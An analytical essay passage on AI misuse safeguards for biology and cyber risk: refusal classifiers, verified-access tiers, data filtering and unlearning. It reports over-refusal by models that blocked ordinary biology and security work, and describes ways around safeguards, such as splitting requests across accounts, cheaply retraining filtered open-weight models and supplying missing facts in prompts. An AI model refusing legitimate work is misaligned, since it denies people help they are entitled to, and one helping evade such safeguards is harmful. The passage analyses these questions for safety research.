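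The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the original 0.38% to the 0.05% measured in December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in the newer comparison, the oldest design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final version refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

More importantly, these rates are shares of all traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with biology. If 2% of requests concerned biology and all the refusals were among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 2.5% of biology requests. That is closer to the topic-wide rule in the invented example than to the narrow one. The true figure may be much lower, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A developer that wants to show its rule is narrow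 should publish the refusal rate for biology requests, and preferably for requests from working biologists.

### Refusing more without detecting more

A model can have a low refusal rate simply because it fails to detect any dangerous requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) therefore tests how well models distinguish levels of risk, using 47 sets of three biology research prompts. The prompts in each set share the same framing, but one is benign, one borderline and one dual-use, meaning the work could serve a good or a harmful purpose.

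The 19 frontier models they tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts. To compare them, Weidener and Brkić used a statistic called Youden's J, which in this setting is

J = share of riskier prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that perfectly separates the two kinds of prompts scores 1, and a model that refuses both equally often scores 0, whether it refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, which suggests that its extra refusals fell on safer work. Half of the models sometimes hedged and then partly helped with dual-use prompts, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

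*BioFirewall* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models had to screen biological sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of the toxin sequences and 6.6% of the benign ones, for a J of about 0.70. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones, for a J of about 0.45. Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many benign sequences with little or no gain in toxin refusals, since the confidence intervals for the two toxin figures overlap.

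Neither test shows that a model can recognise an attacker. The prompts in *RefusalBench* represent legitimate research at every level, so a high J means a model declines the riskier research regardless of who asks. And as *BioFirewall* points out, a model that refuses to engage with a sequence hasn't necessarily screened it.

### A broader rule for a stronger model

Anthropic moved away from narrow blocking in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic's tests had shown the model could give a malicious person capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

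Anthropic describes the extra breadth as a "safety margin". Besides harmful and dual-use requests, the classifier blocks some that are very likely harmless but resemble them. A wide margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through, but it also annoys people. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards, that some sessions stopped partway through a task, and that the over-blocking became a running joke.

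In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe the harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this reduced blocked biology requests by about 85%, and most ordinary questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now get through.

If the first rule blocked nearly every biology request, an 85% reduction still leaves about 15% of those requests blocked, or 1.5 million a day in the invented example. Many of these blocks are intentional. Anthropic still withholds Fable 5's help with virology, toxicology and molecular design, and its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, advises against using the model for professional biology research. In 2025, Anthropic described its classifiers as blocking "a narrow class" of harmful information, but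 for Fable 5 it also blocks much dual-use information.

Blocking a step that also has honest uses is tolerable because a less capable model usually answers the blocked request. At the time of the August update, Claude Opus 5 answered the blocked biology requests. This "fallback" is much better for an honest user than a refusal. It also fits the idea of marginal uplift, because the developer withholds only what the stronger model would add.

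But a fallback protects a step only if the weaker model can't do it either. In the invented attack with four steps, the attacker had a 2.5% chance of success without AI and 25% with unguarded help at the third step. If the weaker model could raise the third step's probability from 5% to 20%, even a fallback that always worked would leave the attacker with a 10% chance. The weaker model therefore needs its own guard, and Opus 5 has one. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 uses biology safeguards similar to those on the older Opus 4.8, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has broader ones like those on Fable 5.

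### When the hard part looks harmless

The main objection to this strategy is that a rule often can't block the guarded step without also blocking honest work. In the 2024 experiment with two models, the part the weak model couldn't do was ordinary programming. Anthropic points out that, in biology, scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

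If an attacker and an honest scientist send the same request, any rule that looks only at the request must treat them the same way. Its J is zero, and more training data won't help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two people. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a related general result, that limiting how much harmful information a model's answers leak necessarily makes the model less useful.

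The objection is correct for some steps, but its force depends on how much honest work involves the step.

Some hard steps have few honest uses. The stages of a biological project that turn an agent into a weapon are probably the clearest example. A narrow block works best on steps like these, because most of its false refusals are mistakes about neighbouring topics, and a developer can reduce these by improving the training examples. The few honest people who need help with the step itself, such as defence researchers, can ask for an exemption.

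Other steps are difficult for attackers but routine for some honest professionals. A rule can't tell these two groups apart, but it may be able to recognize the step and block it for everyone. How much harm that does depends on how many honest people need the step. If it appears in 10,000 of the 10 million biology requests, blocking it causes no more refusals than the narrow rule in the earlier example, although the specialists affected now lose the help completely. That may be justified to prevent a pandemic. But if the step is ordinary programming and appears in a fifth of 50 million coding requests, the same policy blocks 10 million requests and makes the model useless to most programmers, who would switch to another one.

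Cyber offence falls between these cases, because finding and exploiting flaws is also the daily work of security testers. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups (prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign) and responds differently to each. On Opus 5, requests to build exploits, test a network by attacking it, or search compiled programs for flaws may go to a weaker model, while searching source code for flaws stays available. This division is sensible because defenders normally have their own source code and attackers often don't. It protects open-source software less well, because anyone can get the code.

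The rules have affected ordinary work. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", according to SC Media. Two security specialists quoted in the same article agreed. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said the model rejected anything even tangentially related to cyber, including reading a blog post, and Matt Suiche said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Anthropic put fallbacks of all kinds at fewer than 5% of sessions, CSO reported, but a researcher at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that his routine defensive tasks went to the weaker model. These are a few people's early experiences, but Anthropic also acknowledged that a cyber classifier it introduced in July flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as one would expect from the objection if the blocked step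 closely resembles programming.

Sometimes each part of a step is easy and only combining them is hard, so the safeguard has to target the combination. A classifier that reads a whole conversation may recognise when a user is combining the parts. Anthropic also uses slower monitors that examine past traffic more thoroughly than a live classifier can.

An attacker can avoid both by spreading the parts over several accounts or companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists this among the weaknesses of automated monitoring in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). But the attacker then has to assemble the parts without the frontier model's help, which they can't do if assembly is their bottleneck. The main exception is an attacker who learns enough from the model's general explanations to assemble the parts unaided, which a narrow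 block would probably miss.

### Looking beyond the request

Users' behaviour can sometimes distinguish attackers from honest users when their requests don't. The five cases of possible weapons-related research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are a good test of this. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence thinks people rarely ask a model outright for a biological weapon.

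Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic closed the researchers' accounts even though it couldn't tell whether they meant harm. It did so because the accounts combined sensitive work with efforts to hide where the users were and what the work was for. In one case, a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application, and Claude refused it. The block worked as Anthropic intended, but the user immediately tried to reach less restricted models.

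Concealment is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove bad intent. Anthropic doesn't offer its models everywhere, so an honest scientist in an unsupported country also has a reason to hide their location. This monitoring also takes time, so an attacker may get the help they need before anyone notices the pattern. It works better as a supplement to a block than as a replacement, particularly for long projects that require many conversations.

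A developer can also combine the two by applying the same rule more strictly to some accounts than to others. Anthropic says it considers signs of an account's trustworthiness when refining the safeguards on Opus 5, and Leong reports that the company restricted some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models. When attackers and honest users need the same step, this probably helps more than refining the rule's wording, because the account provides information that the request doesn't contain.

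### Why models should still refuse stated goals

It still makes sense to train models to refuse people who say they want to do harm. This adds little to the expense of running a model, because most of the work happens during training, whereas a classifier has to check every conversation. It also causes few false refusals, since honest users seldom say they are planning an attack. Some novelists and safety researchers do write requests that sound that way, but there are far fewer of them than biologists or programmers.

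Anthropic already required this kind of training at ASL-2, its earlier and lower level of protection, and added the ASL-3 classifiers on top. The Frontier Model Forum says that all its member companies include refusal training in their safety policies. It also warns that this training leaves the dangerous capability in the model, and that someone who can train the model further can undo the refusal training.

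Refusal mainly stops people careless enough to state a malicious purpose. In the earlier example, the narrow classifier alone let through ten of 100 malicious requests a day. Suppose 40 of the 100 state their purpose, and the model refuses 38 of those. If the classifier is equally likely to miss a request whether or not the purpose is stated, and the two safeguards fail independently, adding refusal cuts the number that get through from ten to about six a day without widening the classifier.

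It may also discourage people whose requests the classifier wouldn't flag. Some people who openly ask for help with an easy step of an attack could find it in a textbook but won't bother to look. More determined attackers will learn to hide their purpose, which takes effort and can leave the kind of evidence that led Anthropic to close those researchers' accounts.

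## Removing the capability by data filtering and unlearning

A classifier protects a step only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier and train it further until it stops refusing. To protect a hard step, the developer of an open-weight model therefore has to release a model that can't help with that step.

Developers can try to remove a dangerous capability in two main ways. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses or suppresses chosen knowledge. Data filtering removes the relevant material before training, so the model never learns it.

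### Suppressing knowledge or never teaching it

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers can't find a dangerous fact in the finished model and delete it. As *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) explains, hazardous knowledge shares parameters (the model's learned numbers) with general knowledge, so the same parameters may support both a student's biology homework and a weapons project.

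Unlearning methods train a model to stop using dangerous knowledge. A common one is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced along with its test questions. As a model processes text, it computes internal values that represent what the text is about. RMU pushes these values towards a random pattern when the text is about the dangerous subject, and keeps them close to the originals for other text. Circuit breaking is similar, but it turns the values away from their original direction without pushing them towards a random pattern.

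With a little further training, someone who has a model's parameters can usually restore most of the knowledge that unlearning suppresses. A model trained on well-filtered data has much less hidden knowledge to restore, so an attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable data as well as more training.

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore the missing knowledge. It matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Filtering can still help with a closed model, because a user who gets past the classifier then reaches a model with less dangerous knowledge.

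### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They wanted some of the models to know as little as possible about biological threats but to be otherwise normal.

An AI model listed the key terms in 24,453 scientific documents that accompany the biology questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*. A simple search then checked every document in the training data for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set.

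The rest could go on to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents. Keywords alone are a crude test, since a leaflet about food hygiene, for example, may mention pathogens several times and be no use to an attacker. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing used for training, partly because it had few documents to read.

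In practice, O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier less than this design suggests. For pretraining, on 500 billion tokens of web text, they dropped every document the keyword list flagged (8.42%). They made two versions of a shorter final phase, which used 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional text. The strong filter again dropped every flagged document (9.36%), while the weak filter also used the classifier and dropped 4.96%, so the classifier kept nearly half of what the keyword list flagged.

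A data filter can be much less precise than a live classifier. Every mistaken refusal by a live classifier is one that somebody notices, but if a filter drops a harmless document, the model can often learn the same thing from another one. However, honest specialists who need the removed subject lose the model's knowledge of it completely, and the developer can't restore it for them by switching off a rule.

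### What the filtered models didn't know

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP's biology questions, which each have four possible answers. The questions test proxy knowledge, meaning facts related to dangerous work but fairly harmless themselves.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%, so the standard test could hardly distinguish knowledge from this shortcut. They therefore made two stricter versions. One kept 868 questions after removing those that three other models could guess from the answers alone. The other used 1,076 questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the answers side by side.

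The filtered models scored at about chance on the version with separate answers. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, although circuit breaking lowered scores somewhat more. Neither filtering nor circuit breaking noticeably harmed general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them on the documents they had drawn the keywords from. The training ran for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the model's parameters) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it better than any of the alternatives. Earlier methods had typically failed within several hundred steps.

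Filtering also remained effective when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is a practical advantage because many honest organisations adapt open-weight models to their own documents and could accidentally remove an unlearning safeguard.

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared to earlier methods, but an attacker could easily afford to run that many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think the data might be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make,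 and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

A single person who successfully retrains the model can publish the new version for everyone else to download. If 100 people were able to do this, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing it, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. Tamper resistance therefore protects less than the effort required of a single attacker would suggest, unless the data needed for retraining is scarce enough to stop nearly everyone.

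### When the missing facts are in the prompt

An attacker may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by putting the facts it never learned in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions, with the help of an AI model, from the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly when given only the question, but did well when also given the summary that contained the answer.

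Circuit breaking was better here because it interferes with how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one, but none of them withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

This weakness is serious for modern AI systems, which often have search tools. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it may not add much danger, because a person who can search for the information could read it without a model. That is reasonable for people with enough training to understand what they find, but doubtful for novices. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues did much better with AI models than with only the internet, so finding information was clearly not the same as being able to use it. However, those models were unfiltered, so the result doesn't show how much a filtered model with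 a search tool would help.

Filtering is a poor way to guard a step if the facts are easy to find and the attacker's difficulty is understanding them. It is more promising if the facts are scattered, obscure or unpublished, so the attacker wouldn't know what to put in the prompt.

### Going further than filtering

O'Brien and colleagues tried to deepen models' ignorance by replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had an AI model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

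A dangerous sentence can appear in an otherwise harmless text, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which worked better. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

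The largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their results in biology were slightly worse as well. Filtering did not make the models harder to control. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model did.

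Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression during pretraining in *DETER*, also using medicine as a stand-in. They first removed the most medical 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on the most medical quarter of the removed text. Gradient ascent moves the model in the opposite direction from an ordinary step, making it worse at predicting the text instead of better.

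To test the result, they trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with active suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
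| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, active suppression required just over 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone. Applying RMU after pretraining added much less, even though it used the same amount of medical text. The timing of the suppression seems to matter, perhaps because ordinary pretraining keeps repairing useful abilities while the reversed steps damage the unwanted one.

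As a side effect, suppression made the largest model slightly worse at biology questions than filtering alone did, though the additional loss in medicine was much greater. The researchers also had to weaken suppression at that size to keep general performance comparable, so the four rows do not come from identical settings.

The retraining was still small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about as much text as fifteen novels, and roughly 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Every method in the table failed within the amounts of retraining that Glarou and Jaggi tested.

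Filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens here but held up against 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two experiments measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi tested whether the model could predict medical papers as well as a small unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions. A model can probably pick up a subject's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts. In Glarou and Jaggi's longer tests, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, even after it had caught up on predicting papers. Tamper-resistance figures are therefore useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but not for estimating how long a developer's safeguard would last.

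### From test scores to a hard step

These experiments tested knowledge of proxy facts, or medical knowledge unrelated to attacks, in models far smaller than those at the frontier. None measured whether a filtered model would leave an attacker unable to proceed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had not received the usual training to follow instructions. A frontier model can reason at length, search for sources, and detect its own mistakes, all of which might help it work around a gap in its knowledge.

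Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same. This is encouraging, but the size of the gap doesn't show what the filtered model can do, which is what a developer guarding a step needs to know.

The invented attack from earlier shows the difference. The attacker completes the third step 5% of the time without AI. Suppose an unfiltered model raises that chance to 50% and a filtered one raises it only to 6%. In the next generation, the unfiltered model raises it to 90% and the filtered one to 30%. The gap between the models has grown from 44 to 60 percentage points, so filtering prevents more harm than before. But the step is no longer hard, and the chance of completing the whole attack with the filtered model has risen from 3% to 15%.

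The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained behaved a little like this. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of changes to viral proteins.

Filtering is most likely to help with steps where people fail because they have the wrong information. In the DNA task in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, the models' bad advice held participants back even though they could also search the internet. Those models lacked the correct information by accident, but a developer could use filtering to keep it out of later models. Filtering would not protect steps that depend on tacit knowledge, and it would protect the DNA task only until somebody released an unfiltered model of similar ability.

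### Data exclusion in biological design models

Developers of specialised biological models already filter their data. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, and developers usually release them with open weights. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

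Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data from which they had removed various groups of viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, but their performance on other proteins hardly changed. This is a cleaner separation than researchers usually get with text, probably because a database labels each protein with the organism it comes from, so nobody has to judge what a document is about.

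But the effect was uneven. In predicting the effects of changes to a protein, the researchers could be confident of a drop in performance for only one family of viruses, the one on which unfiltered models did best. Two other families showed almost no drop. The average alone would give a misleading impression of how well the filter covered any particular virus.

The filter was also cheap to undo. Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so much larger models might cost more to restore. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein data is public, so attackers mostly don't face the scarcity that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would hold them back.

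One result does favour narrow protection. In a medium-sized model, removing about 42 times as many protein entries increased the overall loss of performance on viruses by only about 60%. When the researchers excluded only some viruses, the effect stayed mostly within the excluded families, because the models didn't readily learn about one family from the others. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the data or the models may be necessary. Controlling new data on a few dangerous families could be practical, since a model would have trouble making up for its absence.

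### Why cyber skill is harder to remove

Filtering suits knowledge found in a few recognisable documents. O'Brien and colleagues use this to explain why filtering works for scientific facts but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. A specific fact about a virus may appear in only a few papers, whereas a model can pick up rudeness from almost anywhere. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

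Much of cyber skill is general too. To find a flaw, a model has to work out what a program does, notice where this differs from what the programmer intended, and test its suspicion. OpenAI's models completed AISI's hardest simulated network in much this way, which looks more like general problem-solving than remembering a document. A model can learn all of this from ordinary code and discussions of ordinary bugs. A developer could therefore remove every article about hacking and still have a model that was good at debugging, and probably at finding flaws. Removing that ability as well might mean removing much of the model's programming skill.

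*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) provides evidence that skills can return in this way. Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal for individual skills in several kinds of models, including models of chess and web text. One chess model was not explicitly trained to respond to check, but it ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model that was. It had apparently learned most of what it needed from the rest of the game.

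When Marosi and Antal later supplied the withheld data, the models learned the missing skill from a small fraction of the data a new model would have needed, and that fraction shrank as the models improved. The same happened with a programming language that the researchers had withheld from a 7-billion-parameter model. They conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that restoring it takes less data as models improve.

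None of these skills is hacking, and a programming language may be unusually easy to recover because it resembles other languages. But cyber offence raises the same concern, because it overlaps with skills that nobody wants to remove. The finding is less worrying for an isolated biological fact. Marosi and Antal report that models learned an arbitrary control rule of equal difficulty much more slowly, so general progress seems to help mainly when the missing skill is related to what the model already knows.

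Some cyber knowledge, such as catalogues of known flaws in particular products, is easy to separate. Removing it would do little to stop an attacker whose model can search the web, because the catalogues are public and defenders need them to be.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

With data filtering, a developer must choose between a model that has the dangerous knowledge and one that doesn't, or pay to train both. Several recent methods try to avoid this choice by confining the knowledge to one part of the model during training, so that the developer can delete that part later.

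*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on a text about virology, for example, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time. Deleting the module removes much of what the model knew about virology.

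The experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for a company's private code. One training run gave results close to those of five models trained separately on filtered data, using a fifth of the computing. The pattern held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A small amount of retraining restored about as little of the deleted knowledge as it did with filtering, and much less than it did with an unlearning method.

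The modules had their greatest advantage over filtering when half of the training data had no labels, which is closer to a developer's real situation. Roland and colleagues measured removal by how much of the normal training an ordinary model would need to predict the removed subjects equally well. The figure was 85% for filtering and 60% for the modules, where lower means more thorough removal. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method and a likely reason for the advantage, which is that once part of a model specialises in a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject also change mainly that part.

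Even 60% leaves a lot of ability behind. Roland and colleagues suspect that in small models, most of what looks like subject knowledge is a general grasp of language, which would explain why removal looks more thorough in larger ones. Their cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted similar papers. Deleting the module removed knowledge of the literature, but the test didn't measure whether the model could still find or exploit flaws. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when an unwanted capability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

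Developers who have already finished pretraining could use the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many smaller networks and use only some of them for each token. The method adds new networks, moves hazardous knowledge from the old networks into the new ones, and removes the new ones before release. This would save the expense of pretraining again. But as with any unlearning, the remaining networks once held the knowledge, so developers would need to check especially carefully that retraining didn't bring it back.

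With either approach, a company could publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for users it had approved.

### What frontier developers disclose

According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier developers include basic data filtering among their safeguards, citing documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues found that, by 2025, no developer had publicly given precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result. Some of this secrecy may be justified, as it is for the threats that Anthropic's classifiers cover. But unless developers publish at least a measured result, outsiders can't tell whether a filter protects a hard step or only removes some alarming documents.

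Filtering alone would be a weak safeguard for a frontier model with a search tool, for the reasons *Deep Ignorance* demonstrated. Rathi and Radford also warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. They still consider filtering worth doing, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give a classifier more text in which to recognise what the user is attempting.

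A developer could test whether filtering protects a particular step by training two otherwise identical models, one with the relevant data and one without. Two groups of novices, each with one of the models and the same search tools, could then attempt a harmless laboratory task like those in the trial by Hong and colleagues. If both groups got equally far, either the missing facts were not what made the step hard, or the novices and their model could find them elsewhere.

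## Restricting the capability to verified users

Filtering takes a capability away from everyone, including the specialists who need it, and a classifier that is given only the request can't distinguish those specialists from attackers. Verified access gives a restricted capability only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The capability stays in the model, but the developer blocks it by default, loosens the block for approved accounts, and records what those accounts do.

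### Asking who the user is

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) sets out a general framework for restricting capabilities to verified users. Its example is a question that either a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack might ask, about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. Wybitul calls refusing the researcher over-refusal and answering the attacker under-refusal. Users can explain their purpose in the chat, but an explanation is easier to fake than an identity document, a university post or a government certificate.

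Under the framework, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and decide what proof each category requires. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge might stay open to everyone, gene-editing protocols might require proof of identity, and the question about viral surfaces might require a biosafety certificate. A classifier checks whether an answer falls into a restricted category as the model writes it. If it does and the user lacks the right credential, the system refuses and explains which check would unlock the answer. If the classification is uncertain, the system could answer but keep fuller records. Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs under $2 per user. He expects it mainly to deter people and to leave a trail for investigators, since intent is hard to judge from a real name.

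A developer can reduce over-refusal by offering verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, so honest users either benefit or are no worse off. Wybitul says safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. Any attacker who passes gets an answer instead of a refusal, so how much safety suffers depends on how many pass, which Wybitul doesn't estimate.

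Reducing under-refusal burdens honest users more, because they have to prove who they are to get answers that used to be open to everyone. But it would also hinder decomposition, since the harmless-looking pieces of a biological project would now require a credential. Wybitul estimates that even if every question related to pathogens required verification, only 0.85% of all queries would be affected. Like the overall refusal rates that Anthropic publishes, this figure averages over all users, and for someone who studies infectious disease, the affected share might be nearly everything they ask. They would at least have to verify themselves only once, which is much less of a burden than repeated refusals.

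Wybitul tested none of this. The schemes developers set up in 2026 are simpler. They mostly approve a whole account or organisation for a broad kind of work, instead of checking a credential for each category of knowledge.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

In February 2026, OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber risk. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* says the scheme is meant to put stronger cyber capabilities "in the right hands". According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent suspicious requests from ordinary users to an older, less capable model. OpenAI then added more access tiers, with a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for customers in the highest ones.

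By May, approved defenders could use GPT-5.5 to find and rank flaws, analyse malware, take compiled programs apart and check that a repair worked. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the safeguards still blocked stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. OpenAI illustrated the levels of access with one published flaw. GPT-5.5 wouldn't write a demonstration attack by default but would with trusted access, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber would try the attack on a live system. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so users who passed the extra checks mainly gained permission to do more.

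In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level blocks from general models, and Daybreak Red provides specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% by default and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, complied with 95.0%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they count whether a model responded, which is easier than producing something that works. They still suggest that a Red account is far more useful to an attacker seeking the most sensitive help, and that Blue access alone adds very little because the general model itself still refuses.

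OpenAI grants both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, and controls access with identity checks, monitoring and signed statements of how customers will use the model. Since September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key. Applicants for trusted access show a government identity document and give basic business information. Under the contract on the application page, giving false information is a breach, and customers must report suspected misuse and may not share their credentials. OpenAI can suspend anyone at its discretion. It concedes on the page that these measures can't prevent all misuse.

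GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cyber risk, has a public version and a restricted one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first and Daybreak Blue customers would get them later. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the first organisations. The public version is even stricter for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. It refuses a broader range of their cyber requests, and monitoring covers more of their activity. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, sometimes in work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity.

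The newest addition is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026. Only some Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reports from CyberScoop and TechCrunch. OpenAI added stricter identity requirements and had the model check in with the company more often during high-risk work. These measures are sensible because the model rarely refuses requests, so preventing misuse depends more on monitoring.

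### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is the public version, with the blocks and the fallback to a weaker model already described. Claude Mythos lacks some of the cyber and biology safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), a consumer guide, says the two behave the same on everything else. This comes close to restricting only the hard step, because ordinary customers lose nothing outside cyber and biology.

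Anthropic first gave outsiders access to Mythos in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect critical software. In October, it merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work and that the merged programme has three tiers. Qualifying customers in each tier can use Mythos 5.1 and the newest Opus and Sonnet models. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's.

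| Access | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Individuals and organisations doing authorised defence |
| Daybreak Red | Developing and testing attacks in authorised research | Those whose authorised work requires it |
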